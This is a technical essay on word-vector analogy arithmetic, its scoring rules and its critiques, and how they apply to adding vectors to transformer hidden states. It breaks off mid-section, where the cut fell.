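# Word-vector analogies and their critiques as a precedent for arithmetic on transformer activations

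## Word vectors, offsets and the parallelogram

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word. A training procedure sets the numbers from large amounts of text so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A static word embedding is a word vector that stays the same in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector whether the text is about rivers or loans. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his co-workers reported that simple arithmetic on such vectors solves analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

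Critics then showed that part of the success came from the way the test worked: the scoring rule, the exclusion of the question's own words as answers, the use of words whose vectors were already close together, and word frequency. In the 2020s researchers began doing similar arithmetic inside transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They add a vector to the model's internal state, and the output shifts towards a related word or a different behaviour. How far the old criticisms apply to the new practice depends on where both kinds of vector come from and what the original tests measured.

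### From co-occurrence counts to vectors

Two training methods produced most of the vectors in this debate. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced one of them, skip-gram. It goes through a text word by word and trains a very simple network to predict the words nearby. At each position it draws a random number R between 1 and 10 and takes the R words before and the R words after as targets, so close neighbours serve as targets more often than distant ones. Every word has a word vector w, for when it does the predicting, and a context vector c, for when it is the target. The predicted probability of finding c near w is

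P(c | w) = exp(w · c) / Σ exp(w · c′)

where w · c is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the words that did occur, which moves w towards their context vectors. Two words that keep the same company therefore end up close together. A sibling method, CBOW (continuous bag-of-words), works the other way round and predicts the middle word from the average of its neighbours' vectors.

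Summing over a whole vocabulary is slow, and a later version of skip-gram avoids it through negative sampling: the network only has to tell real word pairs from k pairs made up with random words. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this version computes. The answer involves pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies predict:

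PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / ( P(w) · P(c) ) ]

Suppose that coffee and cup make up 16 of every million word pairs in a text, and that chance alone would give 2. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(16/2), or about 2.1. Words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts have a PMI of zero. Levy and Goldberg showed that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly factorises a table of these values, with a row for each word and a column for each context word. The vectors compress this table, although training never constructs it. Given enough dimensions, the best solution is w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k, where w and c on the left are the word and context vectors and k is the number of negative samples per observed pair.

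The other method, GloVe, starts from the counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, counted how often each word occurs within ten words of each other word, with nearer words counting for more, and then looked at ratios. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, solid was 8.9 times as likely to appear near ice as near steam, and gas only 0.085 times as likely. Water, which goes with both, had a ratio of 1.36, and fashion, which goes with neither, 0.96. The logarithm of such a ratio is a difference between two PMI values, here PMI(ice, solid) − PMI(steam, solid). Pennington and colleagues wanted the difference between two word vectors to carry this information, and that requirement led them to the equation

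w_i · c_k + b_i + b_k = log X_ik

Here X_ik is the number of times word k occurs near word i, and b_i and b_k are constants that account for how common each word is. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides over all pairs that occur at least once, with a weight that increases with the pair's count up to 100. Differences between vectors are thus part of GloVe's design, whereas Mikolov and colleagues described the success of vector arithmetic as somewhat surprising.

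### The parallelogram

The usual measure of closeness between two word vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / ( |u| |v| )

where |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length plays no part: doubling every number in v leaves the cosine where it was.

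An offset is the difference between two word vectors, such as king − man. The notation a : a* :: b : b* means "a is to a* as b is to b*", as in man : king :: woman : queen. The parallelogram rule is the claim that word pairs in the same relation have the same offset, so a* − a = b* − b. Rearranged, this predicts that the point r = a* − a + b lies near b*. If the rule holds exactly, the four word vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

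A small invented example in two dimensions shows the procedure. Let the horizontal coordinate run from male to female and the vertical one from common to royal, with man at (−2, 1), woman at (2, 1) and king at (−2, 4). Then

r = (−2, 4) − (−2, 1) + (2, 1) = (2, 4)

There may be no word exactly at r, so the program computes the cosine between r and each word vector in the vocabulary and returns the word with the highest cosine.

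| Word | Vector | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|
| queen | (2.5, 4) | 0.995 |
| princess | (3, 3) | 0.949 |
| throne | (0, 5) | 0.894 |
| woman | (2, 1) | 0.800 |
| king | (−2, 4) | 0.600 |
| man | (−2, 1) | 0.000 |

Queen is the closest candidate to r = king − man + woman, although queen − woman is (0.5, 3) and king − man is (0, 3), so the parallelogram does not quite close. A right answer shows only that the expected word was the closest candidate; the score does not measure how nearly parallel the two offsets are. Learned vectors also have hundreds of dimensions without convenient labels, and in them r often lies closest to king itself, which is why the standard search skips the three input words. Picking the word with the highest cosine to r is called 3CosAdd. An alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides similarities instead.

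The idea is forty years older than skip-gram. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed it as a theory of how people complete analogies, and they drew the parallelogram. Their space came from ratings collected by the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people how different 30 common mammals were from one another, two at a time, on a scale from 0 to 10. Multidimensional scaling, which positions items so that the distances between them fit such ratings as well as possible, then placed the animals in three dimensions that roughly tracked size, ferocity and humanness. For a problem such as rat : pig :: goat : ?, Rumelhart and Abrahamson computed the point pig − rat + goat and predicted that people would favour the alternative nearest to it.

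Thirty-five students ranked four alternatives for each of 30 such problems. The alternative nearest the computed point received 70.9% of the first choices, against the 25% expected from guessing. A stricter experiment tested whether only the computed point matters, in which case two different analogies that lead to the same point should draw the same answers from the same alternatives. Over twelve such pairs, the answers differed by more than chance would explain (summed χ² of 109.7 on 60 degrees of freedom). Without the two worst comparisons, the value was still 84.0 on 54 degrees of freedom, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Rumelhart and Abrahamson concluded that the model held to a first approximation, which seems about right. They also taught students three imaginary animals purely through analogies. The students' later ratings of how far each one differed from the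 real mammals correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances in the space.

Choosing among four printed alternatives is easier than choosing from a vocabulary of several hundred thousand words. But the 1973 model was stricter in one respect, because it required offsets to match in length as well as direction, while cosine similarity compares only direction (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017, *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*).

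The parallelogram also had an early competitor. *Parallelograms revisited*, by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, describes a 1993 study of occupation words in which Sadler and Shoben found that a nearest-neighbour rule fitted people's choices better. Under that rule, a person checks whether a* or b is closer to a. If a* is closer, the answer is some word close to b; if b is closer, it is some word close to a*. The rule uses no offset, so the suspicion that similarity alone explains much of how analogies are solved predates the word vectors that made the parallelogram famous. When Peterson and colleagues tried both rules on modern word vectors, the parallelogram was relatively good at predicting people's most common answers, while the nearest-neighbour rule generally did better on the full distribution of answers.

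### The test questions and the scores

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig revived the rule in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They took word vectors from a recurrent neural network language model, which reads text one word at a time, and found that king − man + woman gave a vector closest to that of queen. Their test questions covered only grammatical relations. For the skip-gram paper, Mikolov and colleagues built a broader set, which later papers call the Google analogy test set. They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and joined pairs from the same list into questions. For example, 68 large American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. The full set has 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are semantic (the top five rows below) and 10,675 are syntactic.

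| Category | Example question and answer |
|---|---|
| A well-known capital and its country | Athens : Greece :: Oslo : Norway |
| Any capital and its country | Astana : Kazakhstan :: Harare : Zimbabwe |
| A country and its money | Angola : kwanza :: Iran : rial |
| An American city and its state | Chicago : Illinois :: Stockton : California |
| A male term and its female counterpart | brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter |
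| An adjective and the adverb made from it | apparent : apparently :: rapid : rapidly |
| A word and its negation by prefix | possibly : impossibly :: ethical : unethical |
| An adjective and its "more" form | great : greater :: tough : tougher |
| An adjective and its "most" form | easy : easiest :: lucky : luckiest |
| A verb and its -ing form | think : thinking :: read : reading |
| A country and the adjective for its people | Switzerland : Swiss :: Cambodia : Cambodian |
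| An -ing form and the past tense | walking : walked :: swimming : swam |
| A noun and its plural | mouse : mice :: dollar : dollars |
| A verb and its form with -s | work : works :: speak : speaks |

An answer counts as correct only if the word closest to r, excluding the three question words, is exactly the expected one, so a synonym counts as wrong. Scores still rose quickly. The top three rows of the table are results from Mikolov and colleagues, and the bottom two are from Pennington and colleagues.

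| Vectors | Words of training text | Semantic | Syntactic | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 640 dimensions | 320 million | 8.6% | 36.5% | 24.6% |
| CBOW, 1,000 dimensions | 6 billion | 57.3% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Skip-gram, 1,000 dimensions | 6 billion | 66.1% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 6 billion | 77.4% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 42 billion | 81.9% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

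Besides the method, the rows differ in the amount of text, the number of dimensions and the training settings, which account for much of the rise. When Pennington and colleagues trained skip-gram on their own 6-billion-word corpus, with 300 dimensions, it reached 69.1%, less than three points below GloVe on the same text.

Mikolov and colleagues also defined a relation by averaging the offsets of ten word pairs, which raised the accuracy of their best models by about ten percentage points over using a single pair. A single pair's offset evidently contains much that is specific to its two words rather than to the relation, and averaging removes some of it. In one of their printed examples, the offset from Microsoft to Ballmer, then its chief executive, led correctly from Apple to Jobs but wrongly from Google to Yahoo.

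An overall percentage is hard to interpret when the categories are so uneven. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, noted that the two capital-city categories test the same relation and make up 56.72% of the semantic questions. They also cited earlier results in which accuracy per category ran from 10.53% to 99.41%. Their replacement is BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which come to 99,200 questions by the paper's count, in four groups of ten relations:

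- inflection, such as student : students and follow : followed
- derivation, meaning new words built from old ones, such as life : lifeless and create : recreate
- dictionary relations, such as cat : feline, car : engine and clean : dirty
- encyclopedic relations, such as Athens : Greece, dog : bark and blood : red

BATS accepts several correct answers where a dictionary database lists them, which should make the test easier. For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues left out words that belong to more than one part of speech, such as "walks", which can be a verb or a noun.

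They then trained GloVe vectors with the original settings on about 5 billion words. These vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. Inflection was the easiest group, while only three of the ten derivation relations reached even 20%, and the dictionary relations also scored poorly. Vector arithmetic works for some relations and fails for many, and the Google set contains a high proportion of those it works for. The study's other vectors, which came from a matrix of co-occurrence statistics, typically made mistakes like completing cherry : red :: potato : ? with potatoes, which is a close neighbour of potato and shows no apparent influence from cherry or red.

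### Hidden states in transformers

A transformer language model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It begins with a table of static vectors, one per token, much like a word embedding, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there instead of replacing it. In the common design, at each position,

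h(next layer) = h + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state h is the vector a transformer holds for one token position after a given layer, and the residual stream is the running sum that carries it from layer to layer. The word "bank" starts from the same vector in every sentence, but within a few layers its hidden state differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

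After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the hidden state, and the model converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as skip-gram. The last step of a transformer is thus close to a skip-gram prediction, with the hidden state in place of the static word vector.

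Large transformers are also capable of in-context learning, in which they carry out a task defined only by examples in the prompt, with no change to their trained weights. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", a capable model will normally continue with "Rome". Such a prompt is an analogy question with several example pairs instead of one.

Activation arithmetic adds or subtracts vectors in a model's hidden states. A researcher obtains a vector for "capital of", often by averaging over many examples as Mikolov and colleagues did with ten, adds it to the hidden state for Italy and checks whether the model outputs Rome. This is a* − a + b with hidden states in place of word vectors. The addition has the same form as what every layer does, since each layer adds its output to the residual stream. However, a static offset such as king − man is one fixed vector, whereas the difference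 between two hidden states depends on the sentences around the two words, the token position and the layer. In the word-vector test, the addition is also the last computation before the search for the nearest word. In a transformer, the remaining layers process the altered state and may amplify the added vector, turn it into something else or cancel it. The word-vector test then picks a word from a list that excludes the question's own words. A transformer generates text without that exclusion, so it can output Italy instead of Rome, and its later tokens depend on what it has already produced.

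## Two ways of scoring an answer: 3CosAdd and 3CosMul

The standard search returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with r = a* − a + b. This looks like a geometric test of whether the offset from man to king also leads from woman to queen. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the same search as a sum of three word similarities, with no offset.

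The rewriting takes one line of algebra. Suppose every word vector has length 1, as Mikolov, Yih and Zweig arranged in their experiments. The cosine of two such vectors is simply their dot product, so for any candidate word x

cos(x, r) = x · (a* − a + b) / |r| = [ cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b) ] / |r|

The length |r| depends only on the question, so it divides every candidate's score by the same amount. Ranking by cosine with r therefore gives the same order as ranking by the sum in brackets. The rule returns the word that is most like a* and b and least like a.

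Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, listed the ten best answers to king − man + woman from vectors made with word2vec, the software that Mikolov's team released. Four of the ten answers show this pattern.

| Candidate | Cosine with king | Cosine with woman | Cosine with man | Sum | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
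| princess | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| kings | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Church remarked that the sum is close to the score but doesn't match it. In each row the sum is about 1.13 times the cosine, so the constant factor |r| must be about 1.13. If the word vectors have different lengths, the equivalence fails because each cosine is weighted by the length of the question word's vector, so longer vectors have more influence on the answer.

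The sum also treats a* and b alike. "Man is to king as woman is to what" and "man is to woman as king is to what" use the same three similarities, so they always get the same answer. A word can score well just by being close to either a* or b, as "kings" is to "king".

### When one term decides the sum

Levy and Goldberg objected that one large term in a sum of this kind can outweigh the others. In their example, London : England :: Baghdad : ?, the answer should be Iraq, but the program returned Mosul, a large Iraqi city. They worked through the example with skip-gram vectors and with what they called explicit vectors, which are built directly from the co-occurrence table, without a neural network. A word's explicit vector is its row of PMI values, with the negative ones set to zero. Each column stands for a context word at a particular position, up to two words before or after. The similarities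 for the explicit vectors were as follows.

| Measure | Iraq | Mosul |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with England | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Cosine with London | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| Cosine with Baghdad | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| England − London + Baghdad | 0.217 | 0.244 |

In relative terms, Iraq is much closer to England than Mosul is, because Iraq and England are both countries. But the two words' similarities to England differ by only 0.018, while their similarities to Baghdad differ by 0.038. The larger difference outweighs the smaller one in a sum, so Mosul scores higher. Mosul also scored higher with the skip-gram vectors, where its cosine with Baghdad was 0.755, compared with 0.631 for Iraq.

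Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies the similarities to a* and b and divides by the similarity to a:

score(x) = s(x, a*) · s(x, b) / ( s(x, a) + ε ), with ε = 0.001

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For explicit vectors, which contain no negative numbers, s is the cosine. Skip-gram vectors can have negative cosines, and two negative factors would multiply to a positive score, so Levy and Goldberg first rescaled every cosine to between 0 and 1 with s = (cos + 1) / 2. Multiplying similarities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the score depends on the ratios between similarities rather than their differences. On the explicit vectors, Iraq's similarity to England is 1.6 times Mosul's, whereas Mosul's similarity to Baghdad is only 1.2 times Iraq's. Iraq now scores 0.259 and Mosul 0.236.

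An invented pair of candidates makes the contrast plainer. Their similarities are already on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Similarity to a* | Similarity to b | Similarity to a | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.03 |

Candidate X is a close neighbour of b but has little to do with a*, while candidate Y is moderately similar to both. 3CosAdd ranks X first, and 3CosMul ranks Y first.

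The shift to the 0–1 range is given in a footnote, but it can change which answer scores higher. If the numbers for X and Y were raw cosines from skip-gram vectors, the shift would bring both 3CosMul scores to about 0.95, with X slightly ahead. The shift also affects the Mosul example. Levy and Goldberg reported that multiplication also put Iraq ahead on the skip-gram vectors, by 0.736 to 0.691, but those scores come from unshifted cosines. With the shift that their definition requires, Mosul scores 0.868 and Iraq 0.831, so the wrong answer remains ahead.

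This is because, for a small cosine c, the logarithm of (1 + c)/2 is roughly c minus a constant. Adding up these logarithms gives nearly the same ranking as adding up the cosines, except that large cosines are each reduced by about c²/2. 3CosMul is therefore a mild correction to 3CosAdd on skip-gram vectors, but a different rule on explicit vectors, where the cosines are not shifted.

### What the change of rule gained

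Levy and Goldberg trained both kinds of vector on about 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with 600 dimensions for skip-gram, and tested them on three datasets. The MSR set contains the 8,000 grammatical questions of Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, and the Google set has 14 categories of questions. In the third, SemEval, the program ranks word pairs instead of finding a missing word. For each of 79 relations, it is given a few typical pairs, such as king : crown and police : badge, and ranks several dozen others, such as wife : ring, by how well they fit. The table also includes another rule, PairDirection, which picks the x with the highest cos(x − b, a* − a).

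| Vectors | Rule | MSR | Google | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 3CosAdd | 53.98% | 62.70% | 38.49% |
| Skip-gram | 3CosMul | 59.09% | 66.72% | 38.67% |
| Skip-gram | PairDirection | 9.26% | 14.51% | 44.77% |
| Explicit | 3CosAdd | 29.04% | 45.05% | 38.54% |
| Explicit | 3CosMul | 56.83% | 68.24% | 38.37% |
| Explicit | PairDirection | 0.66% | 0.75% | 45.19% |

Multiplication added four to five points for skip-gram and 23 to 28 points for the explicit vectors, as one would expect from the algebra of the shift. Skip-gram scores far higher than the explicit vectors on analogies when the scoring uses addition, but slightly lower on the Google set when it uses multiplication. Additive scoring had hidden regularities that Levy and Goldberg concluded were already in the co-occurrence statistics and are preserved by neural training.

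Multiplication has brought only a small benefit for skip-gram. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran both rules over the 14 Google categories with his own skip-gram vectors, mainly to compare them with baselines that leave out part of the question. Multiplication gave a mean gain of 0.03, while the accuracy of addition ranged from 0.13 to 0.90 across categories. Church doubted that a result from this one test set would generalise. Every word in the Google set appears in at least two positions of its questions, so a program given the list needs to consider only 905 candidate words instead of 300,000. He wrote a deliberately cheating solver that used this fact, and it reached 98.7%. The ordinary method got 1% right on 190 analogy questions from real SATs, the American college entrance exam.

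The typical errors also remained under 3CosMul. In Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram results, the same wrong word was often the answer to many questions. Fresno, for example, was the incorrect answer to 82 of the city-and-state questions. Wrong answers that recurred ten or more times within a relation made up 39% of all errors with skip-gram vectors and 49% with explicit vectors. On verb questions, choosing the wrong form of the right verb was over ten times as common as choosing the right form of the wrong verb. The similarity to b still dominates in these questions, since "walks" and "walking" are both close neighbours of "walk".

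### Direction alone, and many pairs at once

PairDirection comes closer than the cosine rules to testing the parallelogram claim, because it compares the directions of the two offsets. But it scores poorly on the open-vocabulary sets. For man : woman :: king : ?, any word that lies in the feminine direction from king qualifies, however far away it is, and Levy and Goldberg noted that the search tends to find feminine words that are not necessarily royal. On SemEval, the candidate pairs are already related, so the method mainly has to compare directions. PairDirection beat addition there by more than six points, so direction carries some information about the relation. On the Google set, however, PairDirection scored 14.51% and 3CosAdd scored 62.70%, which suggests that 3CosAdd gets much of its accuracy from nearness to the question words.

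Other rules learn a relation from many example pairs. Mikolov and colleagues had already averaged ten offsets, and Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) tested the idea as a rule called 3CosAvg in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*. The rule subtracts the average vector of the example a-words from that of the example a*-words, adds the result to b and searches by cosine as before.

Their other rule, LRCos, has two ingredients. It trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, to recognise the target class, for example capitals. The known capitals serve as positive examples, and the countries plus an equal number of random words as negative ones. Each candidate's score is then

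score(x) = P(x belongs to the target class) · cos(x, b)

The program looks for the capital most similar to France. Drozd and colleagues tested these rules on the 50 pairs of each BATS relation, holding out two pairs at a time and learning from the other 48. The average accuracies with skip-gram vectors trained on about 5 billion words were as follows.

| Rule | Encyclopedic | Dictionary | Inflection | Derivation |
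|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairDirection | 12.4% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 0.8% |
| 3CosAdd | 26.5% | 9.1% | 61.0% | 11.2% |
| 3CosAvg | 34.6% | 9.6% | 69.8% | 15.2% |
| LRCos | 43.6% | 15.4% | 87.2% | 45.6% |

The comparison is uneven because 3CosAdd gets one example pair, while 3CosAvg and LRCos get 48. The ranking of the rules also varies. On the Google set, GloVe vectors scored 79.6% with 3CosAdd, 79.1% with 3CosAvg and 73.7% with LRCos, while a 1,000-dimensional compression of a PMI table scored 58.1%, 59.7% and 74.6%, respectively. A low 3CosAdd score therefore does not prove that a set of vectors lacks a relation, which was Drozd and colleagues' main argument against using 3CosAdd as a benchmark.

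A high LRCos score is not evidence of parallel offsets, because the rule doesn't use an offset. LRCos needs only a recognisable target class and an answer close to b, and it helps little when the class is incoherent, as with synonyms that mix nouns, verbs and adjectives. The margins between candidates can also be small. For Johnny Depp's occupation, LRCos scored "screenwriter" at 0.36 and the correct answer, "actor", at 0.35.

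### The same sum at a transformer's last layer

A transformer ranks tokens by a dot product, and this decides which of the two scoring rules activation arithmetic resembles. The argument is a derivation from the definitions, not an experimental finding, and it is exact only at the last layer, because any later layer would transform the sum. Write u(x) for the row of the unembedding that belongs to token x, and h(a), h(a*) and h(b) for the last-layer hidden states that the model computes for three prompts. Adding the difference h(a*) − h(a) to h(b) gives token x the score

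u(x) · [ h(b) + h(a*) − h(a) ] = u(x) · h(a*) − u(x) · h(a) + u(x) · h(b)

This is the 3CosAdd sum with dot products in place of cosines. The rescaling before the unembedding divides the hidden state by a single number, which corresponds to |r| and doesn't change the ranking, although some models also add a fixed bias that adds a term to each token's score. Unlike in the word-vector case, the candidates are rows of the unembedding, a different set of vectors from the hidden states in the question, and their lengths affect the score. A token with a long row gets a score of larger magnitude than a token with a short row in the same direction.

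Levy and Goldberg's objection therefore applies at this layer. A token that scores very high under h(b) alone can still rank first regardless of what the added vector contributes, just as Mosul ranked first because of its similarity to Baghdad. The exponential that turns scores into probabilities does not remove the problem. It converts the sum into a product, which resembles 3CosMul, but the factors are exponentials of the dot products, so their product ranks tokens exactly as the sum does.

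In general, no single change to the hidden state can reproduce 3CosMul, which re-ranks the candidates after the model has scored them. Suppose one token's row lies exactly halfway between the rows of two others. Whatever vector a researcher adds, that token's score lies halfway between the other two scores, so it can never beat both. 3CosMul can still rank it first. If the similarities to a* and b are 0.9 and 0.1 for one outer token and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, they are 0.5 and 0.5 for the middle token. When all three are equally similar to a, the products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, and the middle token wins. For a single question, a researcher could add a vector aimed at the winner, but would have to know the winner beforehand.

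Researchers who test analogies on hidden states still tend to score them additively. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, ranks whole sentences by their cosine with the summed vector. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared the scoring rules in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. They fed single words to 13 models, using the final hidden state as the word's vector for the transformers, and ran BATS with the question words excluded as answers.

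| Vectors | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul | 3CosAvg | LRCos | PairDirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 34.8% | 34.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% | 15.2% |
| LLaMA2 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA3 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 4.9% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| OLMo | 5.3% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 0.2% |

3CosMul beat 3CosAdd in only six of the 13 models, whereas averaging over many pairs helped in all of them. We can infer little about activation arithmetic in general from the open language models' low scores, because a word without a sentence is an odd input for these models, and training shapes their final hidden state to predict the next token, not necessarily to represent the current word. Mahajan and colleagues also compared hidden states with other hidden states, not with the rows of the unembedding, so their experiment does not test the derivation above.

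## Removing the question's own words from the answers

The accuracies given so far come from searches that skip a, a* and b, a practice known as input exclusion. Linzen ran the Google questions without it, using skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. The word nearest to a* − a + b was b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%, so no more than about 2% of the answers can have been right. For Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ?, such a search would typically return Oslo.

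Other vectors did somewhat better but still lost most of their score. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) tested GloVe vectors on BATS. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) tested the same GloVe vectors on the Google and MSR questions. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) used the Google questions to test vectors that Mikolov's team had trained on Google News.

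| Study | Vectors | Questions | 3CosAdd with exclusion | 3CosAdd unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe, 300 dimensions | BATS | 26.1% | 6.0% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 300 dimensions | Google | 71.85% | 19.42% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 300 dimensions | MSR | 61.64% | 11.85% |
| Nissim and colleagues | Google News | Google | 74% | 21% |

Schluter found that when the program returned one of the question's words, that word was b in 99% of cases. Excluding the question's words also moved the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors from last place to first on the Google questions. Vectors with 50, 100 and 300 dimensions scored 30.43%, 33.47% and 19.42% without exclusion, and 46.24%, 63.19% and 71.85% with it.

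In the BATS experiment of Rogers and colleagues, however, the correct word was among the five highest-scoring words almost as often without exclusion (43.0%) as with it (44.2%), even though the question's own words now took up some of the places. Without exclusion, the accuracy of 3CosMul also fell less than that of 3CosAdd, from 26.7% to 15.0% on BATS and, in the tests of Nissim and colleagues, from 75% to 47% on the Google set. This is probably because the product in 3CosMul gives less weight than the sum in 3CosAdd to b's perfect similarity with itself. LRCos scored about 44% on BATS either way, presumably because a classifier that has learned to recognise capitals, for example, gives a country a low probability.

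### Why b outranks the right answer

A short calculation shows what it takes for b* to outrank b. Suppose again that all word vectors have length 1. Since r = b + (a* − a), the correct word b* scores higher than b when r · b* > r · b, or r · (b* − b) > 0. Writing out r gives

b · (b* − b) + (a* − a) · (b* − b) > 0

The first term equals cos(b, b*) − 1. For unit vectors, the squared distance |b* − b|² is 2 − 2 cos(b, b*), so the first term is minus half of that squared distance. The condition becomes

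(a* − a) · (b* − b) > ½ |b* − b|²

If θ is the angle between the two offsets, this is the same as

cos θ > |b* − b| / ( 2 |a* − a| )

When the offsets have equal length, the right-hand side is ½, so the angle must be less than 60 degrees. If the example pair is at most half as far apart as the target pair, no angle is small enough.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derived an equivalent condition, which requires the similarity of the offsets to exceed the cosine distance between b and b*. They measured both quantities for the BATS relations in the Google News vectors and found that the offset similarities were positive on average, but smaller than the cosine distances.

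This corrects the explanation, given by Rogers and colleagues and by Schluter, that a and a* are so close together that subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing to add to b. If both offsets shrink by half, both sides of the condition shrink to a quarter, so short offsets do not by themselves favour b. Fournier and colleagues also found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors. The problem is that the offsets' directions differ too much. Closeness does matter once the program excludes b, because the next-best candidate is then often b's nearest neighbour, which may be b*.

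The calculation assumes vectors of length 1, and programs usually rescale the vectors to that length before the test. Schluter objected that this discards information, since the lengths of the GloVe vectors vary. Without rescaling, the 300-dimensional vectors scored 65.32% on the Google questions when the question's own words were excluded from the answers and 25.94% when they were allowed, so the large drop does not depend on the rescaling.

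b can outscore b* even when the offsets clearly have something in common. Suppose cos(b, b*) is 0.6, the two offsets have equal length, and the cosine between them is 0.3. The squared length of each offset is then 0.8. For b* to outscore b, the dot product of the offsets must exceed 0.4, but it is only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so b* scores 0.16 lower than b.

Adding the offset twice would reverse this result. If the program computes b + k(a* − a), the left side of the condition is multiplied by k, and for offsets of equal length the condition becomes cos θ > 1/(2k). The angle θ must then be below 60 degrees for k = 1, about 75 degrees for k = 2 and about 84 degrees for k = 5. In the invented case, any k above 1.67 puts b* ahead of b. But as k grows, r points more and more in the direction of a* − a regardless of b, and other words may overtake b*. The word-vector test fixes k at 1, as the parallelogram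 rule requires, whereas experiments that add vectors to a transformer's hidden states usually tune k.

Because 3CosAdd treats a* and b alike, a matching condition determines whether b* outranks a*:

(b − a) · (b* − a*) > ½ |b* − a*|²

For king − man + woman, a candidate's score is its cosine with king, minus its cosine with man, plus its cosine with woman. With the cosines that Church published, queen scores 0.65 − 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.80. King's cosine with itself is 1, so queen beats king only if king's cosine with man exceeds its cosine with woman by more than 0.20. Nissim and colleagues give this question as an example in which the answer is king when the question's own words are allowed as answers.

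Nissim and colleagues also say that a* is the more common wrong answer on the Google set, which conflicts with the counts by Linzen and Schluter. The counts seem more plausible, because Google questions pair brother with sister, or short with shorter, and in such pairs b is normally closer to b* than a* is. The question man : king :: woman : ? instead pairs man with king, so a* (king) is closer to b* (queen) than b (woman) is.

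### Baselines that leave out part of the question

If b is the nearest word to r, the program's answer after exclusion may simply be a neighbour of b. Linzen tested this with several rules that exclude the question's three words but use only part of the question or use it in the wrong direction.

| Rule | The program returns the word closest to |
|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | a* − a + b |
| Only-b | b |
| Ignore-a | a* + b |
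| Add-opposite | b − (a* − a) |
| Reversed 3CosAdd | a − a* + b*, where the correct answer is b |
| Reversed Only-b | b*, where the correct answer is b |

Add-opposite moves from b in the wrong direction, so if it still finds b*, few other words are close to b. On the plurals, Only-b reached an accuracy of 0.70 and Add-opposite 0.45. The plural of a noun is so often its nearest neighbour that a program can answer most of these questions without any information about the relation. According to Rogers and colleagues, the full 3CosAdd rule added only about 0.10 to the Only-b score. Baseline accuracy was poor for superlatives such as easy : easiest, so the offset must have contributed much more there.

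Linzen compared three sets of skip-gram vectors trained with different context windows, where the window is the number of words on each side that serve as context. The last column of the table is calculated from the others by subtraction.

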